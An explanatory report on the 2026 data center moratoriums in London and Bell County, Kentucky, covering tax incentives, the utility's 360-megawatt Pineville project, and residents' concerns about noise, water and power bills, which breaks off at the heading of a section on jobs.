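# Two-year data center moratoriums in London and Bell County, Kentucky, 2026

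## Why data centers became a local decision in Kentucky

In the summer of 2026, two local governments in southeastern Kentucky adopted two-year moratoriums, or temporary legal bans, on new data centers. A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software, including artificial intelligence. The Bell County Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, voted unanimously for its moratorium on July 2, according to an opinion piece on News From The States. The London City Council approved its own by a 5-1 vote on August 3, as LEX 18 reported in *London City Council approves 2-year data center moratorium, EMS agreement* (2026).

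London is the seat of Laurel County. Bell County, whose seat is Pineville, lies to the southeast, on the Tennessee and Virginia borders. A developer, Murray Industries, wants to build a very large data center in Bell County on land that still has electrical equipment from former coal mines, as Niemeyer (2026) reported in *Bell County passed a data center moratorium. Residents worry that work continues*. News coverage of the London vote doesn't mention any such project in the city.

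### What a hyperscale data center is

Kentucky has had data centers for years, and most people never noticed them. The Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission, a young state agency that studies energy supply, counts 37 of them in *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026), including 24 in the county that contains Louisville. The smaller ones generally have a capacity of 1 to 5 megawatts, according to the Kentucky Lantern's *See where data center developers are looking to build in Kentucky*. A megawatt is a unit of electric power, and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt.

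The recent fights concern hyperscale data centers, which can draw 100 megawatts or more. The energy commission equates 100 megawatts with the average use of about 80,000 homes. By the same ratio, a data center of the older kind uses about as much electricity as 800 to 4,000 homes. The 100-megawatt threshold is a convention, and some proposals are smaller. The city of Pikeville, for example, is exploring a data center of 25 to 30 megawatts. A project proposed in Mason County would use 1.2 gigawatts, close to the full output of the county's coal-fired power station.

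Data centers run day and night at high load and need backup power. Under the usual industry standard, a hyperscale campus of about 400 megawatts needs enough diesel or batteries on the premises to run at full load for at least 72 hours. For neighbors, this makes a data center more like a power plant than a warehouse, which is part of the reason local officials have had trouble deciding where data centers belong.

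### What drew developers to Kentucky

The Kentucky General Assembly has tried to attract data centers since 2024. That year it exempted data center equipment from the state's sales and use taxes, but only in consolidated city-county governments of at least 500,000 people, according to Mondaq's *Kentucky vastly expands data center tax incentives*. In practice, only Louisville qualified. Lawmakers extended the exemption to the rest of the state through *House Bill 775* (2025), a bill so broad that one member called it a "Christmas tree," WDRB reported. Governor Andy Beshear let it become law without his signature on March 27, 2025.

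The current terms, in force since June 27, 2025, appear in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 154.20-220 to 154.20-229*, a section of the state code. The minimum investment depends on the population of the county:

| County population | Minimum investment by an owner, operator or tenant |
|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | $450 million |
| More than 50,000, fewer than 100,000 | $100 million |
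| 50,000 or fewer | $25 million |

A company that only prepares a site for others, with power, water and security, must invest at least $150 million wherever it builds, and its exemption can last up to 15 years. For other projects, the limit is 50 years if the investment is $450 million or more and 25 years if it is smaller. News reports tend to give only the 50-year figure, but a $25 million project in a rural county also gets a generous deal. It can be exempt for up to 25 years with one-eighteenth of the minimum investment required in a big county.

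The tax-free goods include servers, software, cooling systems, substations and backup generators. Replacements and upgrades also qualify, which matters because data centers regularly buy new computers. Lawmakers excluded electricity, construction equipment and permanent building materials from the exemption.

A company can start using the tax exemption before it has invested the required minimum. It first signs an agreement with the Kentucky Economic Development Finance Authority, the state body that approves the incentive. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Memorandum of agreement* section gives the company five years from preliminary approval to invest the minimum. Meanwhile, under the General Assembly's *Exemption for certain data center equipment*, the state revenue department issues a certificate that the company shows to sellers. If the company falls short, the authority cancels the agreement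 and the department bills the company for the unpaid tax, with interest.

It is hard to say how much of the developers' interest the exemption explains. The Kentucky Lantern dates their arrival from the tax break, but technology companies were spending heavily on data centers nationwide in the same years. Kentucky also had cheap power. The Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission places the state's industrial electricity rates among the lowest in the nation, though without giving a price, and credits them partly to the state's refusal to deregulate. A Kentucky utility typically owns its power plants and lines and serves an assigned territory, in most cases at rates approved by the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator. It must also serve any customer in that territory who asks and meets the terms for connection, so it cannot turn a data center away just because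 neighbors object.

Developers care about speed as well as price. The energy commission estimates that a large data center can go from design to operation in 12 to 18 months, while a new substation takes two to three years and a new gas-fired power plant four to six. A site that already has heavy electrical equipment can save a developer a long wait. Niemeyer describes a wider search by developers for idle industrial sites like this, so places that have lost a mine or a mill have something the data center industry wants.

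### How many projects there are

In March 2026 Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities, sister companies that together form the state's largest electric utility, told the Public Service Commission that they had 29 potential data center projects. The figure of "as many as 30" in Niemeyer (2026), *Utilities Report As Many As 30 Data Centers Under Discussion In Kentucky*, comes mainly from that filing and is not a full statewide count. The Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission lists 11 active projects at another supplier, East Kentucky Power Cooperative, which brings the total to 40, not counting the remaining utilities.

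Nor is it a forecast of how many data centers Kentucky will get. Developers often apply in several states at once and build where they find the best deal. The utility sorts its projects by likelihood, and its update of July 31, LG&E and KU's *Mill Creek Unit 6* (2026), gives this breakdown as of late June:

| Utility's label | Utility's estimate of success | Projects | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
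| Inquiry | 10% | 12 | 5,870 |
| Suspect | 20-30% | 8 | 2,345 |
| Prospect | 50-65% | 4 | 2,350 |
| Imminent | 80% | 5 | 1,022 |
| Announced | 95-100% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 29 | 11,587 |

The total of 11.6 gigawatts is nearly two-thirds of the 18.4 gigawatts that Kentucky utilities generated at their summer 2024 peak, but half of it comes from inquiries that the utility gives a one-in-ten chance. Weighting each row by the utility's odds gives roughly 3 to 3.6 gigawatts. That would still be between a sixth and a fifth of the 2024 peak, a very large addition for one industry.

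Byron Gary, an attorney at the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental legal group, told Niemeyer that the utility's odds appear to rest on its "business judgments." Liz Pratt, a spokesperson for the utility, replied that each category reflects "specific, observable actions and commitments." In a 2025 case over new gas plants, the Public Service Commission found it troubling that the utility had offered no evidence for the probabilities it gave to individual projects. An investor-owned utility earns a return on what it builds, so some skepticism about its growth forecasts seems reasonable.

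One of the five "imminent" projects is named Pineville. The energy commission lists Laurel County among the counties with projects "under consideration" but doesn't name any there. The Kentucky Lantern's county-by-county list had no entry for Laurel County as of October 22, 2026.

### What the legislature left undone

Kentucky lawmakers went into the 2026 session promising to protect electricity customers from the cost of serving data centers. Their main proposal was *House Bill 593*, by Representative Josh Bray, a Republican from Mount Vernon. The bill would have allowed a utility to serve a large data center only under a contract that made the data center pay for the transmission lines and other infrastructure it required. Developers would also have paid a $75,000 application fee, meant to discourage those who were only shopping around.

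The bill stems from how Kentucky sets electricity rates. If a utility builds a power plant for a data center and no contract assigns the cost, all of its customers can end up paying for the plant, typically over 20 to 40 years. The Public Service Commission can bar a utility from charging for a plant that turns out to be unneeded, but it has limited ability to shift costs once they are in the general rates.

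The House passed the bill 90-8 on March 4. The Senate did not refer it to a working committee until March 27, and sent it back to that committee after its second reading on March 31. A House committee then added Bray's language to another measure, Senate Bill 197. On April 15, the last day of the session, the House budget committee removed the language, according to Kentucky Public Radio's *Kentucky data center regulations stripped from bill as legislative session closes* (2026).

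When asked who had blocked the bill, Bray said it was "just the Senate in general" and added that Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities had opposed it. Senate President Robert Stivers, who had championed the tax exemption, suggested that investor-owned utilities write their own terms for large customers and take them to the Public Service Commission. The utility had already sought approval for such terms, under which a data center would sign a 15-year contract and pay for at least 80 percent of the energy it expects to use, even if it uses less. On KET's *Data Centers*, a public television discussion in July, John Bevington, a vice president of the utility, praised the bill's aim but objected to a single approach for utilities that operate differently. On the same program, Gary called the utility's terms a useful step but warned that they could not protect other customers if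 the utility built plants for data centers that never came.

Other bills in the Kentucky General Assembly's 2026 session got less far. *House Bill 544*, which also addressed costs for data centers above 100 megawatts, never left its House committee. *House Bill 856* would have required a water study before a data center opened and annual water-use reports afterward. Two Senate bills never left the committee that assigns bills to other committees. *Senate Bill 319* dealt with plans for dismantling data centers on farmland, and *Senate Bill 330* would have limited the secrecy agreements that public agencies sign with developers.

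The failure of Bray's bill only partly explains why cities and counties had to act. The bill was mainly about who pays for power, and it had no rules on noise or on how close a data center could be to a house. Bray acknowledged this, saying of worried residents, "I can't protect you from data centers." The bill would have given local governments some backing by requiring any company seeking the state tax exemption to certify that its project complied with all local requirements.

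So the decision about where a data center may go stayed with local governments. In *Rural Kentucky county passes two-year data center moratorium* (Ramlagan, 2026), Ashley Wilmes, the director of the Kentucky Resources Council, said that Kentucky has no statewide regulation of data centers and that local governments are trying to work out how to zone them. Through zoning, a local government decides which uses it allows on which land. The state does regulate electric rates and new power plants, but the Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission expects that the Public Service Commission will usually not approve a new power plant for a data center until the data center has its zoning in place.

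The state also could not step in quickly, because lawmakers could pass nothing before their 2027 session unless the governor called a special one (Niemeyer, 2026, *Some Kentucky counties and cities are hitting pause on data centers*). The ideas then under discussion would still leave much of the work to local governments. *Kentucky Lawmakers Eye New Data Center Regulations*, a summary by the law firm DBL Law, describes a framework in which counties and cities would hold the hearings, approve the projects and write the detailed rules.

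### How a county or city passes an ordinance

A Kentucky county's fiscal court passes its local laws, or ordinances. It is an elected governing body, not a court of law. The judge-executive, the elected head of the county government, presides over the fiscal court; in Bell County that is Albey Brock. The other members are often magistrates. For example, the minutes of the Garrard County Fiscal Court's *Regular Meeting* (2026) show a judge-executive and five magistrates working on a data center ordinance. Counties can base their authority to act on a state law, KRS 67.083, which the Calloway County Fiscal Court's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026) cites as the source of the court's power to protect public health, safety and welfare. In a city such as London, the elected city council passes the ordinances.

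An ordinance needs two readings, or formal presentations. In Daviess County, members don't vote at the first reading; they hold the second reading and vote at a later meeting, according to The Owensboro Times' *Daviess County Fiscal Court to consider 1-year moratorium on data center applications* (2026). The interval gives residents and developers a chance to learn about the proposal and object. London's council also held its first reading at an earlier meeting, as WKYT reported in *London City Council passes 2-year data center moratorium* (2026), and voted at the second on August 3.

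County moratoriums in Kentucky often cover only unincorporated areas, the land outside any city. Mercer County's fiscal court passed such a moratorium while the small city of Burgin was considering annexing the farmland where a developer had proposed a hyperscale data center. If Burgin annexed the land, the county's moratorium would no longer apply to it, WKMS reported in *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium* (2026).

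Some counties, including Garrard County, have no planning and zoning. Judge-Executive Chris Elleman told Garrard's fiscal court in July that it could not impose a moratorium for this reason. The court took up an ordinance on data centers instead, although no developer had yet approached the county.

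## The data center proposed on former mining land in Bell County

Murray Industries, a Lexington company, owns the Bell County land where the data center could be built. The company's owner, Dale Murray, argued for the project before hundreds of people at the old courthouse in Pineville in late June 2026, according to *Bell County has seen this movie before* (Knuckles, 2026), an opinion column by a writer who grew up in the county. Most public information about the plan comes from Murray's remarks and a utility filing a month later. Neither the company nor the county appears to have published a site plan.

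### The site and the clearing

The land lies along the line between Bell and Knox counties. *Keep Industrial Data Centers Away from Bell County Homes*, an online petition with 1,290 signatures, gives the location as Bell Jellico Mine Road, near Highway 92. People in Knox County have wondered whether a data center was also coming to their county. In August, Burris (2026) reported in *Despite online chatter, Knox County officials say there are no data center* that the clerk of the Knox County Fiscal Court had replied that the county wasn't aware of any.

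People live close to the former mining land. Emily Diaz, a leading opponent, told Niemeyer that her family lives next to the site. The petition describes the area as traditionally residential, agricultural and recreational. That doesn't really conflict with its mining history, since houses and mines have long shared the same valleys in eastern Kentucky.

Workers had cleared large parts of the site before the county voted on July 2. Knuckles reports that some of the clearing was near homes and that the moratorium brought neighbors their first quiet in weeks. Work must therefore have begun by June, before the developer had a tenant. News reports do not give the acreage of the cleared land or of the whole property. A month after the vote, a contractor said that Murray had asked him to clear more land there.

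### Why a former coal site suits a data center

Coal mines use electricity to run conveyors, pumps and ventilation fans, so power companies built heavy lines to them in places with few other large customers. Some of this power equipment remains after a mine closes. A data center developer who finds a site with this equipment may be able to connect to the grid sooner than one who starts in an open field, where the wait for a new substation can be longer than the time it takes to build the data center.

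Developers have also proposed data centers at old industrial sites elsewhere in Kentucky. The Kentucky Lantern lists a TeraWulf proposal for up to 482 megawatts at an idled aluminum mill in Hancock County and a Rubix Data Centers proposal at a former steel mill in Greenup County. Mills like these used a great deal of power when they were running, but a coal mine usually uses only a small fraction of the 360 megawatts Murray has talked about. The equipment left in Bell County therefore can't be enough by itself, though it gives the project a head start on a power connection.

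The 360-megawatt figure comes from Murray, who reportedly said that Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities had that much "additional capacity" near the site. Niemeyer takes the quotation from a report by the television station WKYT. It isn't clear whether Murray meant that power lines near the site could carry another 360 megawatts or that the utility's power plants could generate that much more, and a data center needs both.

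The claim is easier to believe about the power lines than about the utility's power plants. The utility has finished its transmission studies for a 360-megawatt project that is probably Murray's. In October 2025 the Public Service Commission let the utility build two gas-fired plants of 645 megawatts each, and States Newsroom put the total cost at $2.798 billion, including related transmission work. The commission acknowledged that there was no "absolute certainty" that demand from data centers would appear, but found a "reasonable basis" for expecting it. The Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission describes the approval as conditional on that demand developing.

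One of the two plants, Mill Creek 6 in Jefferson County, has a guaranteed commercial operation date of June 1, 2031. The utility's parent company, PPL, has since proposed another gas plant in Kentucky, DiGangi (2026) reported in November in *PPL increases capital plan to $25B with proposed Kentucky gas plant*. PPL sees about 50 gigawatts of potential demand growth across Kentucky and Pennsylvania, mostly from data centers. The utility might be able to supply one 360-megawatt customer from its existing plants, but not every data center on its list. Whether the power near Pineville is really spare may depend on which other customers sign contracts first.

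Even if the supply is there, the site would still need a substation large enough for the load, the data center itself, and cooling and backup systems.

The cost of the electrical work depends on the site. *Powering Kentucky's Growth, Together*, an LG&E and KU page about serving new customers, lists the electrical upgrade for one Louisville data center at $28.4 million. No such figure is public for Bell County. LG&E and KU also state that new customers pay for infrastructure that stands on their own property and serves only them. That rule would cover a substation on Murray's land but not a power plant in another county.

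A share of a new plant would cost far more than the substation. LG&E and KU estimate that new gas plants of the Mill Creek type now cost $3,000 to $3,200 per kilowatt, so 360 megawatts of new generation would cost about $1.1 billion. They have not tied any such spending to Bell County, and their approved rate for very large users requires long-term commitments, in part to protect existing customers. Costs of this size help explain why people ask who would pay if a data center closed early or never opened.

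### How much electricity 360 megawatts is

A megawatt measures how fast a customer uses electricity at a given moment. Energy used over time is measured in megawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that drew 360 megawatts without a break would use:

360 × 8,760 = 3,153,600 megawatt-hours a year

Few data centers run at their maximum all the time. At 80 percent of the maximum, total electricity use would be about 2.52 million megawatt-hours. The utility's terms for very large customers also set the minimum payment level at 80 percent.

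The state energy commission's ratio of 80,000 homes to 100 megawatts allows a comparison with households:

| Average use | Energy per year | Equivalent in homes |
|---|---|---|
| 360 megawatts (100%) | 3.15 million megawatt-hours | 288,000 |
| 288 megawatts (80%) | 2.52 million megawatt-hours | 230,000 |

These numbers are rough and work out to nearly 11 megawatt-hours a year per home. Many Kentucky homes have electric heating and use more, so the same energy would supply fewer of them. Even so, the data center would use many times as much electricity as all the homes in Bell County, which had about 24,000 residents at the 2020 census. Its full load would equal about 2 percent of what Kentucky's utilities generated at their peak in the summer of 2024.

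The calculation also assumes the campus is fully built. Data centers often open in stages, and neither Murray nor the utility has said publicly how quickly this one would grow.

### The utility's "Pineville project"

The strongest evidence that the plan has moved past discussion is in a filing about a different part of the state. When the Public Service Commission approved the Mill Creek 6 gas plant, it also opened a case to monitor whether the plant was still needed. It ordered regular updates on construction, economic development and expected demand (Kentucky Public Service Commission, 2025), so the utility reports on large potential customers about every two months.

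In the July 31, 2026, report, the utility described a 360-megawatt "Pineville project" at the "imminent" stage, to which it assigns an 80 percent chance of success. The description doesn't call the project a data center, but it almost certainly is one, because the projects of all other kinds at that stage total only about 53 megawatts. The Pineville project accounts for more than a third of the 1,022 megawatts in the five data center projects that the utility calls imminent.

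The filing and a later statement to Niemeyer by Liz Pratt, the utility's spokesperson, give this picture of how far the project had come:

| Step | Status of the Pineville project |
|---|---|
| Transmission studies | Complete |
| Reimbursement agreement | Signed |
| Substation | Construction begun |
| Agreement with a tenant | Under discussion |
| Contract for electric service | Not yet signed |
| Local permission | Not addressed |

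A reimbursement agreement generally commits a developer to repay the utility for work it does before there is a contract for service. The filing doesn't include the terms of this one, but a signed agreement suggests the developer has put some money at risk. That would set the project apart from the many inquiries the utility doesn't expect to lead to projects.

The report of a substation is less certain. The filing also covers a 525-megawatt project on Camp Ground Road in Louisville, and the two lines about that project's end user and substation are repeated word for word under Pineville. LG&E and KU's previous report, dated May 29, used almost the same two lines for Camp Ground Road and didn't mention Pineville. Both projects may have reached the same point, or someone may have copied the entry without fully revising it. The Pineville entry describes talks about a tenant agreement as just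 beginning, but its next line describes "detailed discussions" with the potential end user. To explain why the utility considered the project imminent, Pratt cited the completed studies, the reimbursement agreement and the transmission request, but not a substation.

The Pineville project was probably already on the utility's list in May but not among the projects that month's report highlighted. The utility's data center total rose by only about 200 megawatts between the May and July reports, less than the project's 360 megawatts. The project could still have been new in July if other projects dropped out or shrank.

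### What "imminent" leaves out

The utility sorts projects into stages mainly by its dealings with the customer. At a hearing in August 2025, Byron Gary, the Kentucky Resources Council attorney, asked John Bevington, a witness for the utility, whether employees chose a project's stage based on their conversations with the company. The hearing log in the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Notice of Filing of Hearing Documents* (2025) lists two requirements for the last stage, "announced": a formal public decision and a signed contract. As of the July filing, neither the Pineville project nor any other data center on the utility's list had met either requirement.

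Local permission does not appear to affect the rating. When Niemeyer asked about the project, Pratt declined to discuss specific customers and referred questions about zoning and permits to local authorities. This is reasonable for a utility, which has to plan for demand and has no say over land use, but it means the engineers can rate a project "imminent" in a county that has just banned it.

The utility filed the report four weeks after Bell County's vote, but the report's project statistics are from June 29, three days before the vote. Niemeyer read the filing as a sign that the utility believed the project was still moving forward. Pratt's statement in early August supports that reading better than the filing does, because Pratt defended the rating while the moratorium was in force. Neither the filing nor the statement explains how a two-year ban would affect the 80 percent figure.

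A year earlier, in the case over the new gas plants, Hotaling (2025) had recommended in *Direct Testimony of Chelsea Hotaling* that the utility file fuller reports, stating each project's address, who controls the site, the status of its permits, whether it has a tenant, how many projects the developer has experience with and how fast the project's demand would grow. For Pineville, the July report covers the tenant and the start of construction but none of the other items. An entry on permits would have been a natural place to mention the moratorium, which the county had passed four weeks before the utility filed the report.

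Even if the county's ban ended early, the project could have a harder time getting state permits than it would have had in June. According to Burris, Governor Beshear signed an executive order on August 6 that limits state permits for data centers unless the companies can minimize the effects on electricity customers.

The utility has not confirmed that the Pineville project is Murray's, and Pratt did not answer Niemeyer's questions about this. But the circumstantial evidence is strong. Pineville is the seat of Bell County, and the project's 360 megawatts is exactly the amount Murray reportedly said was available near the site. Such a small county is unlikely to have two separate data centers of the same size.

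The rating may have changed since July. The utility filed its next report in the monitoring case on September 30 and answered further questions from Public Service Commission staff, the Sierra Club and other groups on November 11 (Kentucky Public Service Commission, 2025). On October 22, the Kentucky Lantern still listed the Bell County project as planned.

### What Murray promised the county

Murray told the June meeting that the investment could reach billions of dollars, and warned that Bell County would lose jobs and tax money if the project went elsewhere. Knuckles wants binding conditions before any approval, but still calls the economic case "real." The county has been losing people, jobs and payroll for years, and a large project could broaden the tax base, help pay for schools and roads, and bring construction work.

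The claim of billions is plausible. The developer of the much smaller data center that Pikeville is exploring expects to spend $250 million on 25 to 30 megawatts, or roughly $8 million to $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, 360 megawatts would cost $3 billion to $3.6 billion. The comparison is crude, partly because it isn't always clear whether published totals include the computers, which a tenant may buy and replace separately.

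An investment of that size would easily meet the minimum for the longest state tax exemption, though Murray Industries would get a much shorter one if it only prepared the site for someone else. The exemption covers sales and use taxes, not property taxes, so the county could still collect more revenue from the land and buildings. Murray's public remarks, as reported, included no estimate of the increase.

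The jobs are harder to judge because nothing in the reporting shows how many Murray expects or who would get them. A large data center takes far more workers to build than to run. Knuckles cites another proposed campus in Kentucky whose developer projected thousands of construction workers and about 175 permanent jobs on the site. A similar number of permanent jobs would matter in Bell County, especially if they paid well and went to local people, but it would be small for a project costing several billion dollars.

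The warning that the project could go elsewhere is plausible. Developers commonly compare sites in several states, and Kentucky has other idle industrial properties with power nearby. A tenant that has not signed anything can easily choose one of them. Murray Industries, however, can't move its land or the old mining equipment. If the tenant leaves, the company can look for another after the moratorium ends, although the 360 megawatts may have gone to a different customer by then. PPL's chief executive, Vincent Sorgi, has suggested that restrictions in other regions could send more projects to Kentucky and Pennsylvania, which would improve the odds of finding a replacement.

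Coverage of the project leaves out most of what a county would need to weigh the offer, including the exact investment, number of jobs, building size, construction schedule and expected water use. No one has publicly identified the end user either, which is common in the industry. In Mason County, the public learned only in October 2026, after more than a year of secrecy, that Meta was behind a proposed data center campus.

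## What Bell County residents feared, and what the evidence says

Opponents of the Bell County project had organized well before the fiscal court voted on July 2. By mid-June 2026, their petition, *Keep Industrial Data Centers Away from Bell County Homes*, had 1,290 signatures, or roughly one for every 19 county residents. People can sign from anywhere, so the count is a better measure of the attention the project was getting than of local opinion.

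The petition's author wanted Judge-Executive Albey Brock and the magistrates to refuse the project. Failing that, the author asked for public hearings and for studies of noise, traffic and the environment before the county granted any permits.

Residents asked about water, noise, roads and power use at the crowded courthouse meeting in late June, where Dale Murray spoke for the project. According to Knuckles, one unnamed resident argued that whatever affects one family affects all families.

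Most of the answers depend on the data center's design, which Murray Industries has not published. The best available evidence comes from other data centers, most of which are much smaller or not yet built.

### Noise

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove day and night with fans, pumps and chillers (large refrigeration machines). Much of this equipment sits outdoors or on the roof, and it makes a steady hum.

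Backup generators are louder, but they run only during outages and tests. A 360-megawatt campus backed up by 3-megawatt diesel generators, a common size, would need about 120 of them. Testing each one separately for half an hour a month would produce 60 hours of engine noise each month.

Barbara Campbell has lived along a rural road in Wolfe County, Kentucky, for more than 40 years. In LEX 18's *Wolfe County resident frustrated by ongoing industrial hum of data center*, Campbell said the noise began in fall 2023, when Artemis Power Tech set up a data center next door without notice. The noise comes from cooling fans. After the station began looking into complaints, the company hung a tarp over the metal fence around the site, but Campbell was still complaining of constant noise in June 2026. It takes a heavy, solid barrier to block much low-pitched sound, so a tarp was unlikely to help much.

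LEX 18 reports no decibel readings from the property. The Wolfe County case is good evidence that cooling fans can bother a neighbor for years, but Bell County residents can't use it to predict how loud a different data center would be at a different distance.

An engineer could estimate the noise from a site plan. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so ten times as many identical fans add 10 decibels, which most people hear as about twice as loud. In open country, doubling the distance from a compact source lowers the level by about 6 decibels. Noise is harder to predict in mountain valleys, because slopes reflect sound and still night air can carry it farther. The most common type of sound reading gives little weight to low frequencies, so a hum can meet a noise limit and still keep people awake. A useful study for Bell County would measure the existing night-time noise level at the nearest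 houses and report low frequencies separately.

Officials in Pikeville, another mountain community, are examining noise and exhaust from backup power at a data center proposed there, taking into account the geography of the city's industrial park, according to the City of Pikeville's *What the City Is Examining and Why*.

The Kentucky Resources Council has written a model ordinance that covers noise from both cooling and backup power, Ramlagan reported. The council's director, Ashley Wilmes, objects to a Louisville proposal to regulate data centers by floor area, because floor area doesn't reflect how intensively a data center uses its space. Her objection seems right for noise, since two buildings of the same size can hold very different amounts of computing equipment, and the one that uses more power has more heat to remove.

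Distance from homes may matter more than any fence or muffler. An opponent of a hyperscale project in rural Oldham County told Louisville Public Media (2025) that data centers of that size are heavy industry and belong in industrial parks. Two other projects near Louisville, a Meta data center in southern Indiana and a planned 400-megawatt one in Shively, are on large industrial properties. The Bell County site is harder to classify because it has both an industrial past and close neighbors.

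### Water

A data center can cool itself by evaporating water, as a person does by sweating. This saves electricity but uses up water. In a closed-loop system, the same water or other coolant circulates through sealed pipes, picking up heat from the computers and releasing it elsewhere. The operator fills the loop once and tops it up occasionally.

The term "closed-loop" can mislead because it describes only the pipes that carry heat away from the computers. Some operators connect those pipes to an outdoor cooling tower that evaporates water. Saving most of the water requires dry cooling outdoors too, where fans blow air over sealed coils, as in a car radiator. To judge the water use of a project with closed-loop cooling, residents also need to know how the heat leaves the site.

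Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this choice. It takes about 2.4 megajoules of heat to evaporate a kilogram of water. If a 360-megawatt data center ran at full load for a day and removed all its heat by evaporation, it would use:

360 megajoules per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 2.4 = about 13 million kilograms

That is about 3.4 million gallons a day. At 300 gallons a day per household, it would supply more than 11,000 homes, roughly as many as a county of 24,000 people is likely to have. A real cooling tower would use a somewhat different amount, because some heat escapes without evaporating water and operators drain and replace water as minerals build up.

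An estimate for a proposed 1.5-gigawatt data center in Alabama is at the other extreme. Opponents there worry that it would use up to 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to *Lowndes County, Alabama Residents Call for Accountability and Transparency*, a statement from the environmental group NRDC. At the same rate, a 360-megawatt data center would use up to 24,000 gallons a day, as much as 80 homes. The Alabama figure is a projection rather than a measurement, but it is so low for the project's size that the design must evaporate very little water.

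Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling because a dry cooler, unlike evaporation, can't cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air. On hot days the operator may have to run chillers, which use the most power just when people are also running air conditioners at home. The additional fans and chillers can also make more noise. Bell County could therefore get either a loud data center that uses little water or a quieter one that uses a great deal. Limiting water use without limiting noise might encourage the louder kind.

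Knuckles accepts that modern closed-loop systems can sharply reduce direct water use, but calls this "a design choice, not a guarantee," which is fair. Neither Murray's reported remarks nor the utility's filing describes the cooling system.

Pikeville has given its residents a more definite answer. The city owns its water system, and officials are satisfied that it can comfortably supply the volume the developer has described, though they are having the developer's figures independently checked. To give a similar answer, Bell County would need to compare a stated daily demand with the capacity of whichever system or stream would supply it.

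Data centers can also affect water quality. Operators add chemicals to cooling-tower water to control corrosion and bacteria, and some of that water drifts away as fine droplets. The Kentucky Resources Council's model ordinance addresses this release of contaminated water. During construction, mud is probably the more immediate risk, because rain can wash soil into streams from cleared land like that at the Bell County site.

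### Electricity bills

Bell County residents asked about the cost of power in a year when bills were already rising. In February 2026 the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) allowed Kentucky Utilities, which mainly serves customers outside the Louisville area, to collect about $128.5 million more a year. Residential rates rose by 6.54 percent, less than half of the 13.55 percent the company had requested. A settlement with some of the parties would have raised them by 6.74 percent, or an average of $9 a month according to WEKU (2026). The increase was for infrastructure upgrades, storm recovery and other expenses, so it doesn't show what data centers add to bills, but it helps explain why people didn't want to pay more.

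A large new customer can push other people's bills in either direction. Suppose ten equal customers share $1,000 in fixed costs, so each pays $100. What happens when an eleventh customer of the same size arrives depends on what the utility has to build:

| Situation | Fixed costs | Customers | Each pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new customer | $1,000 | 10 | $100 |
| New customer, no new equipment | $1,000 | 11 | $91 |
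| New customer, $200 of new equipment | $1,200 | 11 | $109 |
| New customer leaves after the utility builds | $1,200 | 10 | $120 |

The second row is the argument for welcoming a data center where the utility has spare capacity, as Murray says it has near the site. Consumer advocates worry about the last row.

The new customer pays for the substation and any other equipment on the site that serves only the data center. Power plants and the main transmission network serve everyone, so regulators have to decide how to divide their cost.

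They do this partly by looking at the hours when the whole system is busiest. For each month in a study, the utility finds the hour of highest demand and measures how much power each group of customers used in that hour. Kentucky Utilities proposed averaging three summer months and three winter months. Under that method, residential customers would carry 47 percent of the costs. Averaging all twelve months would lower their share to 42 percent, because homes use the most power in very hot and very cold weather, while many large customers use about the same amount all year.

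The Kentucky Public Service Commission rejected the six-month method for Kentucky Utilities and found that the twelve-month method better suited the utility's pattern of demand. Because a data center runs steadily, this choice should put more of the shared cost on data centers and less on households. But the commission also accepted a reduction in the subsidy that several classes of large customers had been paying to others, which did not favor households.

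The method is not permanent either. The commission told Kentucky Utilities to prepare studies using four, six and twelve months for its next rate case. It also asked for an analysis of how to divide certain surcharges among different customers if data centers arrive. The allocation could be quite different by the time a data center opens near Pineville.

The other protection is the tariff, or set of approved rates and terms, that the utility calls Extremely High Load Factor Service. T&D World reported that the proposed service would cover the customers that need the most power and use it at a steady, high level. Load factor is average use as a share of peak use, so a data center that runs steadily has a high one.

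The main terms of the service the utility proposed in 2025 were a 15-year contract and an 80 percent minimum payment. The February 2026 orders also contained new rules for data center load, which a coalition of advocacy groups said "will take time to evaluate," according to LEO Weekly.

The utility and the state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, argued that the proposed tariff would keep existing customers from paying an undue share of the cost of new plants. WKMS (2025) reported that critics in the case doubted this. The length of the contract is a reason for doubt, because a data center could honor a 15-year contract in full and still leave other customers with 5 to 25 years of payments on a power plant. Another large customer taking its place would reduce that risk, but the risk grows if the company that signed the contract is a small subsidiary that can go bankrupt, unless the utility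 holds a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company.

None of this yet applied to the Pineville project in July, because its developer had no contract for service.

Data centers that buy power from a cooperative may face different terms, so neighboring projects in Kentucky can come with different protections depending on which utility's territory they are in. In October 2025 the commission approved a special tariff for East Kentucky Power Cooperative, whose 16 member cooperatives serve customers in 89 counties, but added its own conditions, according to WKMS (2025).

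The Kentucky Public Service Commission says it takes a cautious approach to new power plants. When it approved two gas plants in October 2025, it said the decision would protect customers from the speculative costs of an expected 1,470 megawatts of growth. The Pineville project alone would make up about a quarter of that growth.

Large customers in Kentucky have already changed their plans. Kentucky Utilities paid two electric suppliers for the right to serve BlueOval SK, a battery company in Glendale, and for removing their equipment. The commission let it record these payments as a "regulatory asset," an accounting entry that lets a utility ask to recover the money through future rates. The commission later listed the battery plant and the proposed data center in Oldham County among the big projects that had met with setbacks or other important changes. It cited the resulting uncertainty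 when it declined to approve the utility's rate settlement as written.

The utility withdrew from the settlement in March 2026 and then asked the Kentucky Public Service Commission to restore it in full. The commission refused in August. Under the settlement, the utility would have kept its base rates stable until August 2028. Without it, the utility has more freedom to ask for another increase before then, whether or not a data center opens in Bell County.

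Residents had good reason to ask about their bills, although the project won't necessarily raise them. The developer can pay for a substation up front, but nobody can promise how regulators will divide the cost of power plants 20 years from now.

### Jobs and the tax base

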